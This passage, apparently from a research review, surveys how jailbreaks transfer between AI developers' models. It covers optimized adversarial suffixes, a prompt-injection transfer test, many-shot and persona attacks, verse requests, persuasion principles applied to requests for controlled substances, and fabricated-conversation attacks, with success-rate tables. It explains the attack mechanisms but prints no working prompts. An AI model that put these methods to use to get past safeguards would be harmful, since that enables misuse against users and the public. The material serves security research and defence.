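$$\frac{0.8}{0.0625} = 12.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.8}{0.5} = 1.6.$$

The attack and the four results are the same in both cases, but someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely would end up 93% confident in the paradigm explanation in the first and 62% in the second.

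Researchers don't know whether the companies would fail together. If they consider both possibilities equally likely, the probability of four broken models under the practice explanation is the average of 0.0625 and 0.5, or about 0.28. The ratio is then 2.8, much closer to 1.6 than to 12.8.

Testing more companies doesn't solve the problem. If all eight models break when eight are tested, and the paradigm explanation still gives this result a probability of 0.8, the ratio rises to about 205 for independent practices but stays at 1.6 for shared ones. For the researcher who can't tell which applies, it rises only from 2.8 to 3.2, so finding out whether the companies' practices are independent would be far more useful than testing four more companies.

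The calculation assumes that only one of the two explanations is true, although the recipe and the practices could both contribute. It also treats breaking as all or nothing. With real data, a researcher would have to choose a threshold, and the results for verse show that this choice can determine whether all the companies count as having failed or only about half.

### Three positions

Angell and colleagues come close to the paradigm view. In 2025 they wrote that transfer exposes "a fundamental flaw in safeguarding," which they located in models' representations, the patterns of internal activity by which a network encodes text. If two networks encode text in similar ways, an attack that exploits a flaw in one encoding should also work on the other. In experiments, they found that more similar models tend to share more vulnerabilities. They concluded that gaps in refusal training's coverage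 of unusual inputs do not fully explain the problem, and that strengthening this training would not be enough to fix it.

The later version of the work, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), no longer mentions a fundamental flaw in its abstract and attributes transfer to shared representations "rather than incidental flaws." This claim concerns why attacks carry over, and it leaves more room for disagreement about whether anything is wrong with the representations themselves.

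The explanation might apply beyond the training paradigm. The 2025 version connects it to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on similar representations. If the hypothesis is right, a company could change its training method and still produce a network with the same weakness. Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers, which developers can audit and update separately from the model, rather than a new training method.

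FAR.AI takes the practice view. It ran the same attacks on four companies' leading models, and some were easy to break while others resisted. In FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) argue that the failures were avoidable because other developers already use publicly described defenses against these attacks. If a company falls below FAR.AI's minimum standard, attackers can break its product in a way that "better engineering could prevent." The report attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defenses, which Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July.

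This view can also explain why some techniques work on several companies' models. The testers reworded publicly known methods because they expected companies to have patched the exact published prompts. Some components worked broadly, while the success of others depended on the model and the subject. If a defense against a technique exists, each company that remains vulnerable has failed to use it, however many companies that is. Timm and colleagues recommend filters on inputs and outputs, monitors on a model's reasoning and internal activity, and training that gives a developer's instructions priority over a user's. All of these can be used within the current training paradigm or alongside it.

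FAR.AI doesn't claim that good practice makes a product secure. Its tests left out attacks that repeatedly probe a live model and adjust to its answers, and FAR.AI says in its report that passing the minimum standard doesn't guarantee security. This limited version of the practice view explains the gap between companies, and it is compatible with every network having a flaw that the best companies have managed to contain.

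The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject an assumption behind much of this debate, that safety is something a model has or lacks. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context the model can't see. For example, a phishing email may only ask the recipient to open a link, and the malicious part is the linked web page, which the attacker doesn't have to show the model. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails.

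They extend the argument to biology, where most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist would need to ask are about general laboratory work. Disinformation is similar, because an attacker can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. They conclude that the main defenses against misuse should be placed where attackers use a model's output, as email scanners are for phishing. They make exceptions for content that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse material, and still see some value in testing models and training them to refuse.

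This argument is mainly about misuse that requires no jailbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor call jailbreaks "potentially fixable" and say that their reasoning applies less strongly to adversarial inputs. They therefore don't dispute that attacks transfer, or offer another explanation of why they do. They argue that a model immune to every jailbreak would still help people who split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. Changing the developer or the training method wouldn't solve that problem, because no training method gives a model information that the user withholds.

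A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but rejects the general rule. It argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system, so developers have to decide case by case.

FAR.AI's tests give some idea of how often a request is recognizably harmful without its context. Timm and colleagues designed half of their requests to be technically specific enough to enable misuse without relying on a stated bad intention. Outside experts generally found that the biology, radiological and nuclear, and cybersecurity samples clearly focused on misuse, or suggested ways to make them do so. In chemistry and explosives, the experts agreed less and noted that requests without a stated intention are easier to read as legitimate.

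## Do optimized suffixes carry over between developers?

Adversarial suffixes are a good test of the first premise, that the same attacks succeed on models from separate developers. Each suffix comes from a computer search against particular models, so there is little doubt about its source. Most suffixes are also meaningless to a reader, so ordinary instruction-following is a less likely explanation when one transfers. In 2023, suffixes seemed to transfer widely between different companies' models. Later tests found much less transfer to the best-defended models, though an attacker who tries a hundred suffixes on each request still breaks many other models.

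### What the search optimizes

The best-known method comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It builds on an observation about handwritten jailbreaks, that a model which starts its answer by agreeing usually goes on to give the harmful content. The search therefore needs no example of a harmful answer. It looks for the suffix $s$ that minimizes

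$$-\sum_{m}\sum_{i}\log P_m(y_i \mid x_i, s),$$

where $x_i$ is one of several harmful requests, $y_i$ is an opening that accepts that request, and $P_m$ is the probability that source model $m$ gives to the opening after reading the request and the suffix. The opening restates the request. Otherwise the search could settle on a string that changes the subject, and the model would agree to something harmless.

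The attack minimizes the same kind of loss as supervised fine-tuning, but it adjusts the text to make acceptance likely instead of adjusting the weights to make refusals likely.

The two sums are why a string might transfer to other models. A string that has to work for many requests on several models is less able to exploit an accident of one model's weights, and is more likely to depend on something that other chat models share. But the formula has no term for models outside the search, so transfer to them is a side effect, and too much searching can reduce it. In one run, Zou and colleagues found that success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, which they interpreted as overfitting to the source models.

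### The success rates of 2023

Zou and colleagues ran the search three times, each time with 25 requests. Two runs used two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model, and the third also used two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. The researchers then tried the suffixes on 388 other requests. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
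|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| At least one of these four works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

These models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (PaLM 2 was a predecessor of Gemini), and none of them was used in the search. Simply asking a model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase worked on 5.7% of requests for GPT-3.5, 13.1% for GPT-4 and none for the other three, so the strings were much more effective than that instruction.

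In the bottom row, the source of the best-known figures, the attacker gets four chances at each request. PaLM 2 also produced eight answers to each prompt, and one harmful answer was enough to count as a success. All the attack rows use the same three strings. Adding Guanaco to the search seems to have raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% and lowered it on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%, but with so few strings the difference could easily be due to chance.

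The attacks worked less often on the newer model from each company, and almost never on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues warned against concluding too much from this, partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may have made GPT-3.5 an unusually easy target. They also noticed that some strings were partly readable, including one with a garbled but recognizable instruction to begin with an agreement. To the extent that a string contains readable instructions, its transfer is less surprising, because every chat model is trained to follow instructions.

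The figures are for the services as they were in 2023. The researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing it and expected their examples to stop working.

### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues repeated the search on the same three combinations of source models and tried the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They searched for longer, used a more varied set of 25 requests, and replaced the original judge, which looked for particular strings in the answer, with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognize harmful content. They measured how much each suffix raised the target's rate of harmful answers.

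The average gain was close to zero on two Gemma models, two Llama 2 models and two versions of Starling, regardless of which models were used to find the suffixes. All six had received safety training by preference optimization. Suffixes did transfer to some models without that training, including MPT 7B and Koala 7B. Two other attack search methods produced the same pattern.

Even within one product line, strings found on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. But the strings often had little effect even on the models used to find them. Those optimized directly on the larger model raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Of three strings optimized on both models at once, two drew no harmful answers from either. Failures like these don't show that two models lack a common flaw, because the search never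 found a reliable attack to test on the second model.

The results are compatible with those of 2023. When Meade and colleagues used the original setup, with its judge and 388 test requests, they got similar success rates on four open models that both studies had tested. Only one of these, MPT 7B, tested transfer, because the other three were source models. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. They conclude that the two studies' results differ mainly because their own study covered more models with thorough safety training, which the earlier study had mostly left out of its open-model tests.

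Preference optimization alone doesn't seem to explain why some models resist transferred suffixes. GPT-3.5 was also trained on human preferences, yet it was the easiest closed target in 2023. In a more direct comparison, Meade and colleagues trained two copies of a small model on the same safety data, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by preference optimization, and found both about equally easy to break. They suggest that the amount of data or the size of the model may matter too.

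Later work also shows that some of the resistance was to one search method, which had trouble finding the suffixes that worked on these models. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, used a different search and kept a wider variety of candidate strings. With up to 20 tries per request, they broke Llama 2 7B on 90.2% of requests and Llama 3 8B on 92.7%, compared with published rates of 43.9% and 9.0% for the 2023 method. In a separate test on Llama 2, a single try was enough for 78% of requests.

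### Tests on newer closed models

The clearest recent test of transfer to leading closed models is in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026), which studies prompt injection. The researchers hid an instruction in material that an AI agent would read, surrounded it with optimized text, and used a program to check whether the agent had carried out the instruction. This avoids disputes about what counts as a harmful answer, but success is harder to achieve than in a jailbreak because the agent has to take the right action with the right details.

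They optimized strings on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, kept those that worked, and tried them on seven other models. The table gives the success rates in percent for strings optimized for a single task and for strings optimized for many tasks at once.

| Target | Single task | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
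| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

The researchers attribute the drop between companies mainly to differences in architecture and training. Size alone can't explain it, since the largest Qwen model has almost 60 times as many parameters as the source model and still followed about a quarter of the injections.

In the same study, a language model wrote readable injections and refined them against GPT-5 itself. These succeeded at most 4.7% of the time, compared with about 45% on Qwen3-4B. Since even attacks made for GPT-5 rarely work on it, a low success rate on GPT-5 for attacks made for Qwen is weak evidence that the two models have different vulnerabilities.

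The test also used only one source model, and searching on several can produce suffixes that transfer better. Nurlanov and colleagues searched on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen together, and their suffixes worked on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% to GPT-4 Turbo, again with up to 20 tries. With a less varied set of source models, their rate on GPT-4 Turbo was 12.2%. These percentages would fit a test set of 41 requests, in which case the number of successes on GPT-4 Turbo would have risen from five to nine.

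Other results from 2026 are mixed. A string that *TAO-Attack* (2026) optimized on Vicuna had an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but rates remained low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. *SlotGCG* (2026), which also optimized on Vicuna, reports effective transfer to closed models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-3.5 is the easy target in many studies, so high rates on it are weak evidence of how its successors or rivals would respond.

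### One string or a hundred

*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, November 2026) seems at first to reverse the trend. Rajput and Subramanyam collected 1,686 suffixes that other researchers had found by searching on small Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They trained a small neural network to generate similar suffixes, then tried these on other models without adapting them. The new suffixes jailbroke Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-Small-24B and Olmo-3.1-32B on every request. Llama 3.2 belongs to the same family as one of the source models, but none of the source models came from the developers of Mistral or OLMo.

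In the tests with 100% success rates, Rajput and Subramanyam generated 100 suffixes for each request and counted a success if any one of them produced an answer that a safety classifier judged harmful. They also measured the success rate with fewer suffixes on an older model, Llama 2 13B. The table compares those results with the rates expected if each try were independent, $1-(1-p)^K$, where $K$ is the number of suffixes and $p$ is 5%, the measured success rate for a single suffix.

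| Suffixes tried per request | 1 | 15 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured success rate (%) | 5 | 48 | 73 | 84 | 96 |
| Rate expected from independent tries (%) | 5 | 54 | 72 | 92 | 99 |

The two rows are close, so on this model the generator behaves much like a source of attacks that each work about one time in twenty. The perfect scores on Mistral and OLMo could come from individual strings that are no more effective. The same arithmetic helps reconcile the June and November results, because a success rate per try can't be compared directly with a rate per hundred tries. An attack that works 2% of the time would succeed at least once in 100 independent tries about 87% of the time. GPT-5 might not break that often, since its few failures may be concentrated in a few tasks.

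On GPT-4o the generator succeeded on 45% of requests, which would mean a success rate of about 0.6% per string if every request were equally easy. The variety of the source models mattered here as well. A rival generator reached 1% when trained on suffixes from Llama 2 alone, and 22% when its training suffixes also came from Vicuna and Guanaco. When 100 of the 1,686 original suffixes were picked at random, at least one of them worked on 32% of requests. These suffixes came unmodified from searches on models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, so this is transfer between developers in the strict sense.

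With so many tries, it is unclear how much of the success came from the suffixes themselves. Rajput and Subramanyam compared their generator with other attacks, but not with plain requests repeated 100 times. In the earlier experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, repeating plain requests 100 times got at least one harmful answer from Llama 2 for half of the requests. Plain repetition might therefore have a success rate well above zero on Mistral and OLMo too.

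Making so many attempts also increases the attacker's risk of being caught. On a hosted service, the company's monitoring would have many chances to detect a hundred versions of the same harmful request, each followed by odd text.

### Why newer models resist

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told The Cognitive Revolution that gibberish strings still work, but that strings found on open models now transfer somewhat less well to closed ones. He suggested that this is "perhaps" because companies' training pipelines have become less alike, making it harder to find an open model that resembles the target. Two other explanations are that companies have become better at training models to resist the strings, and that filters catch them.

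The results for Qwen fit Gleave's explanation well, since the strings survived large changes in size within one company's models and mostly failed outside them. Small differences in training can also stop a string from working. *Snare* (2026) reports near-zero transfer, in both directions, between a model and a copy given light defensive fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning had only made the copy harder to break, strings found on the copy should still have worked on the original. But the defense was designed to hinder suffix searches, so it may have led the search on the copy to strings that don't work on any model.

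Other evidence fits this explanation less well. The two Llama 2 models share a developer and generation, yet strings didn't carry over between them. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal representations and found more transfer between similar models within groups of related models. Between groups, however, more similar pairs had somewhat less transfer. If only resemblance to the target mattered, it should have increased transfer between groups too.

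Better safety training has stronger experimental support. Wertheizer and colleagues tried 2,000 attacks from 20 source models on five open models. Against Mistral 7B, 36% of the attacks from other models succeeded. After a short round of extra training on 30 harmful requests, with no adversarial suffixes, the rate fell to 1.1%, and it was no higher on the other four models. The training deliberately moves a model's representations of harmful requests away from those of another model, so the drop alone could also support Gleave's view. But attacks that the researchers developed directly on the retrained models also became less successful in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model, which suggests that the training made the models more resistant as well as a poorer match with the source. On Llama 3, however, an attack in which a language model rewords the request still succeeded 42% of the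 time, down from 50%.

Transfer also fails on open models that researchers run without filters, so filters can't explain every failure. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) found that suffixes optimized on Mistral 7B had no success on Google's open Gemma models, and the six resistant models in the study by Meade and colleagues had no filters either. Filters may account for some of the failures on hosted services. Text that looks like gibberish is easy to detect, and in 2023 Zou and colleagues noticed what appeared to be an input filter in Claude's chat interface that was missing from the API.

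For open models, then, training is the best-supported explanation for the resistance, and filters aren't needed to explain it. For GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, outsiders can't tell the three explanations apart. Only the companies can do the decisive experiment, which is to run the same kind of search directly on the closed model's weights. If the search quickly found working strings, the model would be vulnerable to suffixes, just not to the ones from Qwen, as Gleave suggests. If it found none, training would explain the resistance.

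### How far suffixes support the first premise

Optimized suffixes support a weak form of the premise, that some vulnerability to this kind of text extends beyond any one company. Strings optimized on open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta have jailbroken an OpenAI model, and new strings modeled on them have jailbroken models from Mistral and the developers of OLMo. These organizations built their models separately, and the attackers did not adapt the strings to the targets.

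No single string has reliably broken models across the industry, and this kind of transfer is less reliable now. Even in 2023, the four attempts together broke Claude 2 on only 2.1% of requests. In the June 2026 test, the success rate was below 2% on three of the four closed models from other companies. The newest closed models in any of these tests date from 2025, so the results don't directly measure how well suffixes work on the systems that companies sell at the end of 2026.

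It is also unclear what the vulnerable models have in common. They may respond to particular patterns in the strings, which would point to a specific shared flaw. Or their refusals may be somewhat unreliable, so that almost any strange text eventually gets a harmful answer if tried often enough. Testing 100 random strings of the same length on the same models would help distinguish these explanations. If the random strings did nearly as well as the optimized ones, the optimized strings' success on several companies' models would be evidence only that none of those models refuses every time.

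## Many-shot and persona prompts

Unlike optimized suffixes, most many-shot and persona prompts have no source model. People write them in ordinary language, often with a language model's help, and try them on whatever model is available. Their success on several companies' models is therefore usually recurrence rather than transfer, and is weaker evidence of a specific shared flaw. But readable prompts have worked far more often than suffixes on recent models from leading companies. Several research teams have also sent identical text to every model they tested, which more directly tests the first premise, that the same attacks succeed on separate developers' models.

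### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input, without changes to its weights. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that lists English words with their French translations, which leads the model to translate the next English word. Researchers still don't agree on how networks do this, but the ability makes models much more useful. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) describes earlier work in which performance kept improving as researchers lengthened prompts up to a million tokens.

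Many-shot prompting uses this ability to counter refusal training. The prompt contains an invented conversation with examples of compliance, followed by the real request. Refusal training shifts the model's next-token probabilities toward a refusal, while the examples shift them toward a helpful reply. With a handful of examples, a refusal usually remains more likely, but with hundreds it may not.

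The attack became practical when developers lengthened the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), windows held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and some held a million or more by April 2024. Anthropic told competing developers about the attack before publishing it.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack on Claude 2.0 with harmful requests, yes/no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions that the invented assistant answered with insults. Five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. On the harmful requests, the share of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

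To compare developers, Anil and colleagues used only the personality questions. They tested Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and found that about 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the undesirable answers. They left out Google's models, which didn't provide the probabilities needed for the analysis. The technique worked on models from four companies, but the test was mild, because answering "yes" to a question about psychopathic traits doesn't give anyone dangerous help.

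The examples don't have to be about the same subject as the final request if they are varied enough. When Anil and colleagues drew examples from every harmful category except deception, the attack worked about as well as usual on a request for help with deception. It failed when the long run of examples contained only discriminatory answers. Varied examples seem to teach the model to answer every request, rather than only requests on the topics shown. An attacker therefore doesn't need to have any dangerous information on the subject they are asking about.

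### The power law and what training changes

Anil and colleagues measured how the probability of a harmful reply depends on the number of examples, $n$. On average, it followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful reply})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

The left side is large when the harmful reply is unlikely. $C$ sets the model's initial resistance, $\alpha$ sets how quickly more examples reduce it, and $K$ is a floor that no number of examples can get below. The table shows an invented case with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$ for two models, the second with twice the initial resistance of the first.

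| Examples in the prompt | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a harmful reply when $C = 8$ (%) | 0.03 | 1.8 | 14 | 37 | 61 |
| Probability of a harmful reply when $C = 16$ (%) | 0.00001 | 0.03 | 1.8 | 14 | 37 |

Doubling $C$ makes an attack with one example about 3,000 times less likely to succeed, but an attacker can cancel the improvement by using four times as many examples. A developer who tested only short prompts would therefore wrongly think the problem was solved. To stop the attack at every prompt length, the developer would have to bring $\alpha$ close to zero or raise $K$.

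Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised $C$ but left $\alpha$ almost unchanged. Anil and colleagues then trained models on many-shot attacks of up to ten examples, each followed by a harmless reply. Tests with up to 30 examples again showed a higher $C$ and the same $\alpha$, and Anthropic wrote that such training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

The same law describes how models improve at harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, as the number of examples grows. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also learned faster from examples, so fewer were needed to jailbreak them. Anil and colleagues suspect that the attack relies on the same mechanism as useful in-context learning, which would make it hard to prevent the attack without impairing that learning. If they are right, the weakness comes with an ability that every large language model gains in pretraining,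 so we would expect to find it in models from different developers.

Later experiments by Ackerman and Panickssery, who had also worked on the 2024 study, weaken that conclusion. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some many-shot attacks that ended with a proper reply. In half of the attacks, they replaced the model's own markers for who is speaking with imitations, because a company that hosts a model can strip the real markers from a user's text.

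Before this training, with 48 examples in the prompt, the model replied appropriately to 56% of the questions in one harmful dataset and 4% of those in a dataset of insults. Afterward, those rates rose to 98% and 100%, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On three of the four datasets, adding examples no longer made the harmful reply more likely. The model could still learn a harmless number task from examples as well as before, so the training had partly separated the attack from in-context learning.

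Ackerman and Panickssery think their training worked better than Anthropic's because it included the imitation markers. But their evidence comes from only one small model, with a context window of 8,192 tokens. On the fourth dataset, more examples still helped the attacker a little, and they estimate that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 examples, about four times as many as the window can hold. The training may therefore also have only delayed the problem on that dataset.

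In the 2024 study, putting a warning about jailbreaks before and after the user's text reduced the success rate of a 205-example attack on Claude 2.0 from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals to the prompt reduced it only to 54%. Any company that hosts a model could add such a warning without retraining the model, but Anil and colleagues didn't measure how much the warning would interfere with ordinary use.

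### Leaving the assistant character

A language model is pretrained on text by novelists, scammers, chemists and teenagers, and to predict that text well it must be able to continue it in any of their voices. Later training makes the voice of a helpful and harmless assistant the default but leaves the others available, and a persona jailbreak tries to get the model to use one of them instead.

The best-known early persona prompts told ChatGPT to play a character that could "Do Anything Now", or DAN. *Do Anything Now* (2023) examined such prompts as users had written and shared them. In their study of jailbreaks written in verse, Bisconti and colleagues describe DAN prompts as carefully crafted and combining several techniques.

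Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues soon automated this work in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023) by having a language model write prompts that steered the target model toward a personality likely to comply with a given type of request. GPT-4 gave harmful answers 42.5% of the time, up from 0.23% without a persona. The researchers also applied the method to Claude 2 and the open model Vicuna. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the prompts became a standard test for later models.

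*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, on 1,100 combinations of persona and question from a dataset by Shah and colleagues. The models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions without a persona, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with one. Since the prompts for all three models came from the same set, this is fairly direct evidence that the same persona attacks work on different developers' models. But many of the questions invite the model to express the character's views, such as an extremist's opinion of how society should treat women, and it is easier to get a model to voice offensive views in character than to give accurate instructions for a weapon.

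Lu and colleagues also looked for the assistant character inside the networks. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They recorded the average internal activity for each role, then used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the directions along which these averages differed most.

In all three developers' models, the most important direction ran from fantastical or dramatic roles, such as bard and trickster, to sober ones, such as evaluator and analyst. The default assistant was close to the sober extreme. Roles fell in nearly the same order along this direction in every model, with correlations above 0.92 for each pair of models. The orderings matched less well along less important directions, and along the third, Gemma's was almost unrelated to the other two.

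To test whether this direction affects behavior, the researchers defined an "Assistant Axis" as the difference between the average activity of the default assistant and that of the other roles. Pushing a model's activity toward the assistant end made persona jailbreaks less successful. The model usually engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. Pushing the other way slightly increased harmful answers and made models more willing to claim a human life story or an invented name.

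Much of this structure seems to come from pretraining. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main directions in the pretrained version of Gemma, before any assistant training. When they pushed pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama toward the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Later training apparently builds the assistant partly from characters learned in pretraining, and Lu and colleagues conclude that this later training "only loosely tethers" the model to that assistant.

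A model can leave the assistant character without becoming harmful. In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen a role in the first turn of a conversation and a harmful request in the second. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The content of the role also mattered. Qwen complied more often as a demon than as an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

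Lu and colleagues then tried to hold models in place with a method they call activation capping. At selected layers of the network, it changes the activity $h$ to

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0),$$

where $v$ is the direction of the Assistant Axis, $\langle h, v \rangle$ measures how far the activity lies along it, and $\tau$ is a minimum based on the model's typical behavior. If the activity is above the minimum, nothing happens. If it falls below, the formula adds back the missing amount.

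In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Given starting rates of 65% or more, at least a quarter of the prompts would still work. Capping needs no retraining, so developers could use it to reduce this weakness in models built in the usual way, even though the weakness appears in three companies' models and comes partly from pretraining.

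Many-shot and persona prompts may even work through the same process. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes that a model behaves as if it held beliefs about which persona it is supposed to be, and that each example in the prompt is evidence for or against one of them. In a simplified version,

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ examples} = \text{starting odds} \times r^{\,n},$$

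where $r$ is how much likelier an example is if the speaker is a compliant character than if it is the usual assistant.

Suppose the starting odds are a million to one against the compliant character and each example multiplies the odds in its favor by 1.1. The character's probability is only 1.4% after 100 examples, but it reaches 50% after about 145 and 99.5% after 200. A model could therefore look safe when tested with 100 examples and fail with 200. The researchers report that the version they fitted to real behavior could predict where the sudden change occurs. On this view, a one-sentence persona prompt immediately gives the model strong evidence about who is speaking, which many examples build up gradually. Pushing a model along a direction like the Assistant Axis changes the starting odds instead.

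### The same verse and the same appeals

Other prompts reframe the request without giving the assistant a new persona. Bisconti and colleagues, for example, tried requests written in verse on 25 models. Their results for each of the 20 handwritten poems show transfer more directly than the average does. The two most successful poems each worked on 21 models, and the least successful worked on six. GPT-5-nano resisted all 20, so no poem worked on every model.

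Fifteen models, from six of the nine companies, answered at least 70% of the poems harmfully. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for all of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 45%, and GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 10% each. With only 20 poems, one answer changes a model's score by 5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

The judges' instructions probably raised these rates. The judges could label an answer unsafe for giving practical instructions, but also for "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request". An answer that played along with a poem but revealed nothing useful could have counted as a success. The human raters largely agreed with the judges, but they used the same instructions.

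A model has to understand a poem before it can answer the request hidden in it. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some small models gave fewer harmful answers than larger models in the same family. On the converted benchmark requests, the rate of harmful answers rose with size within the GPT-5 family, from 1.5% for the smallest model to 6.1% for the largest. But of OpenAI's two open models, the smaller had the higher rate, with 23.3% for gpt-oss-20b and 8.9% for the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Poor comprehension may explain some refusals, but it can't be the main reason that results differ between companies.

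Persuasion is a more everyday kind of framing. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven principles of influence from social psychology on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. Every request was for help making a controlled substance. Each principle had one prompt that applied it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that didn't. The study ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, 126,000 in total.

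Compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones. The table gives the averages across the three models, in percent.

| Principle | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (an easier related request comes first) | 47 | 83 |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23 | 45 |
| Social proof (others do the same) | 57 | 76 |
| Authority | 25 | 35 |
| Scarcity (time is running out) | 54 | 63 |
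| Liking | 19 | 26 |
| Reciprocity | 24 | 31 |

All 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, which was statistically significant in 19. This consistency is the study's best evidence that the effect isn't limited to one company's models. Meincke and colleagues call the effect "a general property of how today's LLMs behave".

The size of the effect is harder to generalize. The researchers chose six substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, and small changes to a prompt can affect the result most in such cases. The same appeals might have no effect on requests that the models firmly refuse. An earlier test on GPT-4o mini found a larger increase, from 33.4% to 72.1%, but that model was older and some of the requests were easier.

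Commitment accounts for about a third of the total increase across the seven principles. Meincke and colleagues compare it to the human tendency to act consistently with earlier choices. But the conversation in the commitment condition, unlike the control, contained an example of the assistant answering a similar question. In-context learning from that single example could produce much of the same effect.

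The researchers' general explanation is that models learn social patterns, such as deference to experts, from human writing, and that human feedback then rewards polite and cooperative answers. Models from rival developers would share both influences. But the social patterns come from the text rather than the training method, so a model trained quite differently on the same writing might also respond to flattery. This kind of recurrence could therefore be evidence of a common cause without showing that the cause is the training paradigm.

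### Forty fabricated conversations

Most of the studies of personas, verse and persuasion lack a source model. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) has one, so it tests transfer in the strict sense. Its attack combines the two main ideas of this section. It shows the target a fabricated conversation in which the assistant has already accepted a role or scenario and begun to help, then makes the harmful request. An evolutionary search generates the conversations, keeps the ones that get the most harmful answers and varies them.

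The researchers ran the search on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and selected 40 conversations that received the highest harm score. They then sent these unchanged to five closed models. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 5. A 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could follow with some extra research, and a 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could use.

| Target | Score 0 | Score 4 or 5 | Score 5 |
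|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 36 (90%) | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 28 (70%) | 7 |
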